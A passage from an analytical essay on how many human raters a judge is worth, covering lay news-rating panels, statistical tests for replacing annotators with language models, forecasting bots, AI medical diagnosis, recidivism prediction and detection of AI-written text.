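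Removing raters who answer at random makes a panel of a given size more accurate, but it does not raise the ceiling, which is what an unlimited panel could achieve, because averaging would have cancelled their answers anyway. In the formula, r₁ and √p rise by the same proportion, so the ceiling does not change. The ceiling rose from 0.71 to 0.76, so random answers cannot be the whole explanation.

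Selection could still have raised the ceiling if the people who dropped out shared a particular error, such as trusting any article that looked professional. This matters most for the comparison with three journalists, because only the own-search panels passed that test and only they lost so many people. The link-review panels may have stayed below three journalists because they did not have the same dropout, or because they relied on links chosen by others, so one poor link could mislead several raters at once.

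A search requirement is useful to a platform that hires raters whether it screens out unsuitable people or informs the raters. The distinction matters more to a platform that wants to add a search step for moderators it already employs, since that platform would get only the benefits of the search itself.

### When a search leads people astray

Other experiments have found that searching can make people more likely to believe false news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which American adults judged popular news articles with and without encouragement to search online. Professional fact-checkers decided which articles were true and which were false or misleading.

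The table shows how much searching changed the probability that people would rate an article as true, in percentage points.

| Study | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1: separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2: same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3: same people before and after, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
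| 4: same people before and after, articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5: separate groups, searching required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

These results conflict with Resnick and colleagues' less than they seem to. Searching increased belief in both true and false articles, but a correlation depends on how well raters separate misleading articles from accurate ones. The gap between belief in true articles and belief in false ones widened slightly in the two studies with separate groups, which most resemble Resnick and colleagues' design, but the gap narrowed in the three studies that asked the same people twice.

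The general rise in belief would still be a problem for a platform that uses a fixed cutoff. Suppose the platform labels every article that a lay panel rates above 5 for misleadingness. If searching lowers all the ratings by half a point, the platform could label fewer of the false articles even if the panel ranks articles better than before. It would have to set a new cutoff after adding the search step.

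Timing does not account for the difference between the two teams' findings. Resnick and colleagues' raters judged articles months after publication, when more reliable coverage should have been available. But Aslett and colleagues' third study was similarly late, and searching still increased belief in false articles.

The search results people see may matter more. In the fifth study, a browser extension recorded Google's search results. People who searched for information about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site in 38% of cases, compared with 15% for a true article. The increase in belief was concentrated among people who saw low-quality results. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. This comparison is not experimental, so the people who saw unreliable results may have differed from the others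 in other ways.

When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that used that phrase returned an unreliable source 63% of the time, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" never did.

Searching in this way can lead raters to make the same errors. If ten raters paste the same headline into the same search engine, they will probably see much the same pages, and averaging their judgements won't remove errors that come from those pages. Resnick and colleagues required raters to submit the best evidence, which may have encouraged them to look beyond the first results, but the experiment did not test that requirement separately.

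The effect of searching also seems to depend on the material. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online for information about them. Their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. A platform that introduces a search step should therefore test it on its own posts against expert labels before relying on the exchange rates from news articles.

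### Liberal and conservative raters

In the own-search condition, it took 2.13 liberal raters, 3.40 raters on a politically mixed panel, or 5.48 conservative raters to do as well as one journalist.

Liberal raters may have matched journalists more closely because journalists lean liberal and the two groups shared a bias. In the paper's model, the groups would then have similar offsets, and this agreement would arise even if liberals were no better at recognising misleading articles. Alternatively, the liberals in this sample may have known more about the news or been better at finding evidence, which would have brought them closer to both the journalists and the truth.

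Both explanations predict the same level of agreement with journalists, so that measure cannot distinguish them. Comparing political and nonpolitical articles would help, because a shared political bias should matter most on political stories, while greater skill at checking evidence should also be visible in articles on topics such as health or sport. A better test would use claims that court records or official data later settled, since these would provide a standard that doesn't depend on journalists.

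Liberals and conservatives disagreed less after doing research, whether they searched for themselves or reviewed links. So part of the original gap probably came from people who lacked information and relied on their political sympathies instead. But the difference between 2.13 and 5.48 comes from the condition in which people searched for themselves, so a substantial gap in agreement with journalists remained after they had looked for evidence.

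Recruiting only liberals in order to use fewer raters could work for small panels but fail for large ones. Suppose liberal raters have an average correlation of 0.56 with a journalist and 0.55 with one another. For conservatives, the figures are 0.46 and 0.50, and the correlation between a liberal and a conservative is 0.35.

Two liberals would then score 0.64, compared with 0.62 for one liberal and one conservative. But as the panel grew without limit, the score would approach 0.76 with only liberals and 0.77 with an even mix. Each conservative predicts the journalist less well than each liberal does, but adding conservatives raises the limit because their errors differ from the liberals' and partly cancel them.

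These numbers are invented, but they fit Allen and colleagues' finding that panels of Democrats clearly outperformed mixed panels only when the panels were small. Broomell and Budescu credit Hogarth with showing, more generally, that experts who lower the average correlation within a group can be more valuable than those who are individually more accurate.

A panel's political balance also affects whether people accept the outcome. Each article had 18 liberal, 18 conservative and 18 other own-search raters, and Atreja and colleagues analysed what they wanted platforms to do. A majority of liberals wanted action on about as many articles as a majority of conservatives did, but conservatives wanted somewhat more action against liberal sources, and liberals wanted more against conservative ones. A one-sided panel might therefore call for action on the usual number of articles but target too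 many from the other side.

Many disagreements were not about politics. On 146 of the 368 articles, between 30% and 70% of the raters wanted the article labelled as misleading. Whether or not those articles were labelled, the decision would go against the wishes of at least 30% of the raters, even though all of them had looked for evidence.

The researchers limited coordinated rating by assigning articles to raters at random. Partisanship can strongly motivate volunteers to rate content, according to Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*. Raters who coordinate have almost completely correlated errors, so a hundred of them could be little more informative than one.

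### The cost of a panel

Resnick and colleagues estimate that replacing one journalist with lay raters who do no research would cost $5.50 per article, for eleven raters at $0.50 each. But they measured one journalist as equivalent to 7.69 of these raters, which implies a cost of $4 for eight raters.

Searching takes longer and should cost more per rating, but four searchers can replace eight people who do no research, so searching saves money as long as each searcher costs less than $1. A platform would also have to pay for recruitment. At the study's pass rates, it would screen about 3.6 people for every qualified searcher and 2.4 for every qualified rater who does no research, though it could spread that cost over all the articles each person went on to rate.

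Matching three journalists takes sixteen searchers, compared with four to match one, and raises the correlation with a held-out journalist only from about 0.65 to 0.73. At $1 per rating, the cost would rise from $4 to $16 per article. Sixteen searchers would still be cheaper than three journalists if each journalist cost more than about $5.33 per article, which is ten minutes' pay at $32 an hour.

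Lay raters who do no research would fall short of three journalists even if a platform paid for all 54 ratings, at $27 per article. A platform with that budget would do better to pay fewer people to look for evidence.

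## Language models as annotators and judges

Lay raters cost less than experts, but a platform still has to recruit them and pay for every item they label. Many researchers now use a language model instead, putting the instructions a rater would get into a prompt and taking the model's answer as the label. They call a model that labels data an "annotator" and one that rates the output of other software a "judge".

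Researchers have developed several tests of whether a model can replace one human rater. A model that passes is roughly as good as a typical rater. The tests don't measure how many raters the model is equivalent to, so models with rater equivalences of one and ten can both pass.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that needs at least three people who have labelled the same sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. The procedure is:

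1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, work out how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the model's label matches them. For categories, this is the share of the remaining people who chose the same one. For numerical ratings, it is the typical distance from theirs.
3. Count the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
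4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. If it is, the model beats that person.
5. Repeat for everyone, with a statistical correction for running several tests.

The winning rate is the share of people whom the model beats, and the model passes if it is at least 0.5.

The margin accounts for the lower cost of a model's labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are trained workers such as students, and 0.2 when they are experts, whose time costs the most.

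The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose three moderators label 100 posts. On 70 of them, the first moderator and the model match the other two moderators equally well. The moderator does better on 18 and the model on 12, so their shares, counting ties for both, are 0.88 and 0.82. With a margin of 0.2, the model counts as beating this moderator, even though the moderator did better more often. With a margin of 0.1, it does not. In the paper's experiments, almost every model failed when the margin was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3.

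Holding models to a looser standard when comparing them with experts makes sense for a researcher with a limited budget, but less sense for a platform that uses experts because mistakes on the posts they review are especially serious.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, the strongest being GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o passed on six of the ten. Results also varied between questions about the same items. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled to judge asymmetry and irregular borders.

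The basic test works poorly when some labels are rare. In one dataset, people rated how consistent summaries were with the original articles, and they gave the top score 89% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B passed the test on this question because it also gave mostly top scores. Across all the questions about the summaries, its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.12.

Moderation has the same problem, because most posts are acceptable. Suppose three moderators agree on all 100 posts in a sample and remove five of them. A system that never removed anything would tie with each moderator on 95 posts and lose on five, a difference of 0.05. With a margin of 0.1, it would still beat all three moderators and pass with a winning rate of 1. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to items with rare labels, and a platform would need to use it.

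### Replacing one person in a large group

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether replacing a person with a model noticeably changes how much a group agrees. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, then replaced one person's labels with the model's and recalculated it. They repeated this for each person, on many random samples of the items, and averaged the results.

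The model passes if the average alpha is within a margin above or below the original. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items, so it reflects how much human groups normally vary.

He and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4o mini on two datasets. In one, people had rated films from 1 to 5. In the other, crowd workers had judged the truth of political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

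| | Film ratings | PolitiFact claims |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Result for the model | Passed (p = 0.004) | Failed (p = 0.155) |

He and colleagues conclude that models are better substitutes for people on matters of taste than on tasks that require knowledge. GPT-4o mini used the truth scale differently from the crowd workers, avoiding "true" and "false" and favouring the middle category.

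The test result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the model changed alpha by only 0.002 on the PolitiFact claims. The test failed because the estimates varied too much to rule out a difference larger than the margin, which doesn't show that such a difference exists. One person in a group of 43 also has little influence on alpha. Even random labels lowered it by only 0.008, so the test could hardly distinguish a good substitute from a bad one.

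PolitiFact had already published expert verdicts on these claims, but the test did not use them. A model could therefore fail for disagreeing with the crowd workers, even if it matched the expert verdicts more closely than the workers did.

### Panels of three

Both of these tests follow particular people across many items. That is often impossible with crowd work, where each person may label only a few items and the dataset may not record who labelled what. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced a test that needs only three or more human labels per item. Three of the authors had also developed the alternative annotator test. The new procedure is:

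1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats.
2. Pick three human labels at random for each item and calculate alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second, and add a margin equal to 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the first alpha.
5. Repeat 300 times. The model passes if the result is above zero at least 95% of the time.

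In the earlier example, a system that never removed anything would fail this test. The three moderators agreed perfectly, so the margin would be zero and any loss of agreement would count against the system.

How closely a model must agree with people to pass depends on how closely people agree with one another. When a model replaces one person on a panel of three, one of the three pairs of raters is still two people, and the other two pairs each contain a person and the model. If people agree with one another at an alpha of a and with the model at an alpha of m, the mixed panel's alpha is roughly (a + 2m)/3. With plenty of items, the model passes if this is higher than a − 0.1(1 − a), which means m must be higher than a − 0.15(1 − a).

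| Agreement between people | Margin | Agreement the model needs with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | Below 0 |

The level of agreement with people that a model needs to pass the test falls quickly as people agree less with one another. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. At that level, a model could pass even if it agreed with people less than half as well as they agreed with one another. Random guesses could in principle pass when human agreement is below about 0.13, and in Omar and colleagues' simulations they began to pass once it fell below 0.1.

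Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Eleven of the datasets did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. This rose to 95 when each model used its best prompt, although choosing the best of several results makes a lucky pass more likely.

Whether a model passed the test depended more on the task than on the model. Every text model passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a hate speech dataset or a dataset about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, agreement among three people had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with even the best model reduced it to 0.61. The most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets.

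In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher when the panel included the model. The test used by He and colleagues could have failed some of these models, because it counts a large increase in agreement as a difference from human behaviour. An increase is usually welcome if a platform wants consistent decisions, but if it wants to represent a range of opinions, the increase may be a warning that the model ignores minority views.

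About 100 items are often enough for the test. In simulations with a known right answer for every item, models that were more accurate than the human raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate models passed under 5% of the time. On the real datasets, models that passed with 300 items needed about 115 on average. That average excludes models that failed with 300 items, some of which might have passed with more.

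One dataset of small images also had known right answers. People were correct 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is the best evidence that the test can identify good raters, but most of the images were easy for people, whose alpha was 0.88, so it is weaker evidence for tasks like hate speech.

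A model can also pass overall while agreeing poorly with a smaller group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the panels came from all the raters. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 demographic groups. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three models failed among Latinx raters.

### As good as one person, or worth several

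Suppose people's ratings correlate with one another at 0.4 on average, and everyone uses the scale in the same way, so alpha is also about 0.4. Three models correlate with a single person at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55. All three are above the required 0.31, so with enough items they would all pass AltRA-Test.

By the formula for averaged ratings, the average of four people's ratings would have a correlation of 0.54 with another person's, and the average of five would have a correlation of just over 0.55. The first model therefore has a rater equivalence of less than one person, the second exactly one and the third about 4.7. A platform that wants to replace a single rater might accept any of them, but only the third could replace a panel of three.

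Calderon and colleagues provide a finer measure, the average share of items on which a model does at least as well as the person left out. It can rank models, but it does not convert into an equivalent number of people. They prove that a model would reach the maximum score of 1 by always giving the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the average. The maximum therefore corresponds to a different number of people in each dataset.

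In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, 36 people rated how well ten types of advertisement would fit at 31 places in a chatbot's answers. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of about 0.66 with the people's average. GPT-5 matched the average better than 29 of the 36 people matched the average of everyone else's ratings.

The average of two randomly chosen people did about as well as the model, even though the model outperformed most people individually, because averaging two people's ratings removes much of the individual noise. The participants were all from China, most were highly educated, and they rated advertisements in only seven answers, so the figure of two may not apply elsewhere.

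### When people disagree

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. The three authors, all PhD students, independently labelled 100 texts from each study. They then gave 13 models the same instructions. Agreement among the authors ranged from an alpha of −0.02 for whether a speech used emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning.

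| Average alpha | Seven studies where people agreed more | Seven studies where people agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between people and a model, without Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |

Models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers to label some of the texts, and the workers agreed with the authors less than the models did.

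People and models had trouble with the same texts. In the studies where people agreed more, models matched one author about 89% of the time when the other two authors agreed, and 66% of the time when they did not. Nakamura and colleagues infer that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement, so a model's label isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from a person's.

When the instructions were rewritten for a study in which the authors had agreed poorly, alpha between the authors rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with them. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. The experiment covered only one study, but it shows that unclear instructions can account for a large share of disagreement. A clearer rule doesn't guarantee better labels, because people can apply a bad rule consistently.

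The human benchmark was modest because the three raters, who were also the authors, had no training or practice on the tasks and did not discuss difficult texts. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5, one of the models in the comparison, also helped to write the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow. A model that matched these three people may not match a platform's trained moderators.

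Low human agreement lowers the requirement in AltRA-Test, as the table of thresholds shows. In the alternative annotator test, it makes the results noisier, so a model usually needs more items to pass. If there are many categories, however, the model and the person left out may both match no one else. Each such tie counts for both of them, which makes passing easier. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise using a margin of at most 0.1 when agreement is low and reporting the agreement alongside the result.

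Rater equivalence can become very large when people agree little, because each extra person adds a lot to the panel. Consider two tasks on which a model's correlation with one person is 79% of the highest correlation that a panel of any size could reach:

| Correlation between two people | Model's correlation with one person | People the model is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.61 | Just over 1 |
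| 0.1 | 0.25 | 15 |

The model that takes 15 people to match is much worse at predicting any one person's rating. It takes that many only because each person's rating predicts other people's so poorly. If a platform needed 15 moderators to match a model because the moderators disagreed this much, that would be a stronger reason to rewrite its policy than to praise the model.

### Shared error among models

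In the advertising study, the average rating of several models matched people only slightly better than a single model's did, while adding people to a human panel improved the match substantially. The study suggests that models may be less independent of one another than people are, which fits Kohli's finding that nine models' votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. If so, a platform may not be able to get the benefits of a human panel cheaply by running several models.

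Suppose several models each have a correlation of 0.66 with people's average rating. If the models have a correlation of 0.85 with one another, then by the ceiling formula the correlation between their average rating and people's cannot exceed 0.66/√0.85, or 0.72, however many models are used. If their correlation with one another were only 0.5, the limit would be 0.93.

Combining different prompts or models also brought small gains in the replacement tests. Omar and colleagues took a majority vote over three prompts to the same model. The vote passed in 41% of the combinations of model and dataset, compared with 35% to 37% for the individual prompts. Calderon and colleagues found that combining models from different companies worked no better than giving one model four correctly labelled examples.

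Disagreement between models can still be useful. In the 14 political science studies, two randomly chosen models gave different labels to about 8% of the texts on which the three authors agreed and about 25% of those on which they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose that people review the texts on which models disagree. This would catch many ambiguous texts but miss any text that all the models mislabelled in the same way.

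Models can also make the same errors as people. If moderators and a model both mistake ordinary expressions in a dialect for insults, replacing a moderator with the model would leave agreement unchanged, and the model would pass the test. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect such errors. Rater equivalence has the same limitation, as does any other method that uses only labels from people who make these errors. To detect them, a platform would need a separate standard, such as rulings from people who speak the dialect.

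### Judging research

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, needed far more comparisons of AI-generated research ideas and reports than experts could provide, so they used GPT-5.5 as the judge. They checked it on ten pairs of reports. For each pair, a different group of five people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise individually chose the better report.

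GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It chose the same report as the majority in eight of the ten pairs. No judge could have scored much higher, because the experts disagreed so often that even always choosing the majority's favourite would have matched only between 72% and 78% of the individual votes, depending on how the votes were divided.

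The sample is too small to show that GPT-5.5 was better than a typical expert, because the 95% confidence interval for its 68% ran from 54% to 80%. The percentages are also not enough to work out how many experts it would take to match GPT-5.5. Depending on how the votes were divided, the majority of three experts would have agreed with a fourth between 51% and 75% of the time, so matching GPT-5.5 could take more than three experts or fewer. Artiles and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to help evaluate their own method for generating ideas. They disclose that two of them co-founded a company that sells research tools.

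Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found a much less favourable result in *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the 95% interval around the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model was probably worse than one person and may have been little better than chance.

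A score of 60% would have been slightly above a single expert's level on the AI-written reports, but it was far below a person's level on the safety proposals. The two human figures come from different experts and different material, so they don't show that safety proposals are easier to judge.

Newer models did not do better on *TASTE*. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) also reports that two other recent models scored near chance. In the advertising study, by contrast, more capable models generally agreed more with people, with correlations ranging from 0.55 for the small model Qwen3 8B to 0.66 for GPT-5. A platform that upgrades its model can't assume the new one will be a better judge, and would have to compare it with people again.

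## Forecasting, medicine, reoffending and AI-written text

Some tasks have a factual answer that eventually becomes known, so researchers can score people and machines against it instead of against other people's labels. For example, an election produces a winner, doctors confirm a disease, and researchers know which articles they generated with a chatbot.

### Ten forecasters and ten bots

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events, such as a company filing to go public by a certain date. In its tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of ten bots, which are programs that search the news and prompt language models for forecasts. Metaculus selects the professionals for their past accuracy and the bots for their scores on questions the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't join the team by being lucky on the shared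 questions.

On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bot team's score is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 75%, the score is −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score for six tournaments:

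| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 is equivalent to giving the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026, the difference was about 1%. Newer models and better tools for using them probably each explain part of the improvement. A simple Metaculus bot with a standard prompt came second of 96 in mid-2025, while the best such bot came 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

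Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been slightly better than the professionals or clearly worse. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The bots did less well individually. When Metaculus ranked all forecasters separately in spring, professionals took nine of the top ten places. In summer they took six, including the top four.

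In the spring, pooling added roughly 2.4 points to a typical professional's score. The ten professionals averaged 22.6 points individually, and their team scored about 25, estimated from the leading bot's average of 20.5 on the individual ranking and the 4.5 points by which it trailed the team. The bot team was 1.25 points behind the professional team, so it scored higher than the average professional but lower than the ten pooled. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the leading bot missed five of the 99 questions.

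The professionals could also see one another's forecasts and discuss them, so their individual scores already included some of the benefit of working in a group. A panel of people who never communicated might have started with less accurate individual forecasts and gained more from pooling them. The professionals had three days for each question, whereas the bots had the last hour and a half of that period.

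Adding more bots made the team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. Much weaker members can move the median away from a good forecast. The formula for averaged ratings, which implies that extra raters never hurt, assumes that all raters are equally good.

ForecastBench also compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best models are now probably as good. A reader commenting on an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, objected that the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. If the newer result uses the same comparison, one model may be as accurate as the median forecast of a whole group.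 However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the newest models did not answer the same questions as the superforecasters.

### Physicians who worked alone

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians.

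박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that generalists without textbooks or internet searches were right on only 22% of the 304 journal cases. If they were otherwise similar to the physicians who had these references, the references raised accuracy by 14 percentage points.

But the study compared MAI-DxO with physicians working individually, although specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). An earlier version of the study had the same weakness. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* calls that version's 21 generalists a panel, but they had no access to colleagues. They were right on 19.9% of the cases.

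If each physician independently had a 36% chance of finding the right diagnosis, at least one member of a group of three would find it 74% of the time, and at least one of four would find it 83% of the time. It would therefore take four generalists to match MAI-DxO on the hard cases and three on the emergency cases, even if the group always recognised the right answer when someone suggested it.

The real number is probably higher because physicians tend to get the same cases wrong. Suppose each physician has a 60% chance of being right on half the cases and a 12% chance on the rest, which still averages 36%. It would then take nine physicians to reach an 83% chance that at least one is right.

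A group also has to choose among its members' suggestions. This can be easier for a diagnosis than for a yes-or-no question, because wrong diagnoses often differ from one another. If two of five physicians name the right disease and the other three each name a different one, the right answer wins with two votes, which would not be enough on a yes-or-no question.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups by combining diagnoses from a set of over 40,000 that people and language models had made from more than 2,100 short case descriptions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups were significantly more accurate than groups of only people or only models, especially on open-ended questions with many possible answers.

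Mixed groups did better partly because people and models failed on different cases. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports that people often knew the diagnosis when the models failed completely, and that even the weakest model improved human groups. Physicians who seem much less accurate than a model can therefore still improve a group's answer. It is uncertain how much they would add to MAI-DxO, because the models in that study were older and the gap between people and machines may have been smaller.

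This evidence suggests that a group of generalists would have narrowed the gap with MAI-DxO, but a small group would probably not have closed it on the hardest cases. Specialists might have closed it, since they know more about particular diseases and may make different mistakes from generalists.

The group could also have shared test results. In the simulation, each physician chose which tests to order, so two physicians with the same patient could have different evidence. Combining only their final answers would leave some of that evidence unused.

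Сизов reports that much of MAI-DxO's advantage came from stronger underlying models, and that discussion between its agents added to it. The results come from simulated cases and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, do not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with a Boston hospital to test the system in practice.

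### Predicting new arrests

Some American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2018, Dressel and Farid compared it with 400 online workers, most of whom presumably had no experience of criminal justice. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from a set of 1,000 and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. About 20 workers judged each defendant.

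Individual untrained workers were right 62% of the time on average. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the pooled predictions of twenty workers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference that was not statistically significant. The workers saw seven facts about each defendant, whereas COMPAS used 137.

The pooled workers and COMPAS gave the same prediction for 69.2% of defendants. Together with their accuracy, this implies that both were wrong about 18.5% of defendants. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 11.5%. The workers and COMPAS both misjudged some defendants who looked dangerous but did not reoffend, and some who looked safe but did.

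Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and found nearly the same result. They then changed two features that may have helped people. They withheld feedback from some participants, because the original workers learned whether each prediction was right before making the next one, which judges rarely do. They asked others to predict arrests for violent crime, because almost half the defendants in the original data were arrested again, and more serious outcomes are much rarer.

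| Prediction | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | Always predicting no arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| New arrest for a violent crime (11%) | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

For violent crime, people without feedback did much worse than if they had always predicted no arrest. They overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. Feedback corrected much of this error. COMPAS was no more accurate than always predicting no arrest.

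Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people could rank defendants by risk. In one dataset, 9% of people on probation went back to prison. When participants had detailed information but no feedback, the half they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, only slightly better than the 50% expected from a random ranking. The LSI-R, another risk assessment tool, reached 74%, and a statistical model the researchers built reached 80%. Details such as employment and drug use improved the model's ranking, but people ranked defendants about equally well with and without them.

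Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of separate participants, whereas the claim that untrained people could match COMPAS was strongest for the pooled group. These averages don't show whether pooling would have helped in the violent crime experiment, because that depends on whether participants made the same mistakes. If each person had a 60% chance of being right about each defendant, independently of everyone else, the majority vote of 21 people would be right about 83% of the time. But if everyone overestimated the risk of the same defendants, the majority would still be right only 60% of the time.

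PoliSciData summarises a reanalysis of Dressel and Farid's data in which statistical models produced better probabilities than the crowd. The workers had answered only yes or no, so the crowd's probabilities presumably came from the share who answered yes. Such shares tend to be overconfident, as the frequency combiner's results showed, and calibrating them might have reduced the models' lead.

New arrests are also an imperfect measure of reoffending. Some people commit crimes without getting caught, and the police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. People and software could correctly predict who would reoffend and still score lower, or they could learn to predict police behaviour rather than reoffending.

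### Readers who knew how chatbots write

Detecting AI-written text is one of the cleanest tests of human judgement, because whoever generates an article with a language model knows for certain that it is AI-written. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested people on 300 articles, half written by people and half by AI. The AI articles came in five batches, produced by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The researchers paraphrased one batch to make it harder to detect, and for another they instructed o1-pro to make its writing seem more human.

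Nine freelancers took part. Four rarely used language models, or never used them for writing. The other five often used them for tasks such as editing, but had no training in detection and received no feedback during the study. The researchers recruited four of these five after one frequent user did exceptionally well on the first batch.

The inexperienced readers identified 57% of the AI articles in that batch but also called about 52% of the human articles AI-written. They did little better than chance, yet were confident in their answers. The frequent users identified 93% of the AI articles and flagged only 3% of the human ones.

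All five frequent users judged the full set of 300 articles. The error counts below follow from the published detection rates.

| Reader or detector | Wrong answers out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Five frequent users, individually | 12, 13, 15, 36 and 64 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 |
| Pangram, a commercial detector | 6 |
| Pangram's version for humanised text | 5 |

The frequent users misjudged 9% of the articles on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of five such users would have been wrong on about two of the 300. The panel's majority was wrong on one, so the five seem to have shared very few errors, unlike the lay raters who judged news. This is possibly because they relied on different cues. In their explanations, some focused on typical AI vocabulary, while others noted formulaic structure or a lack of originality.

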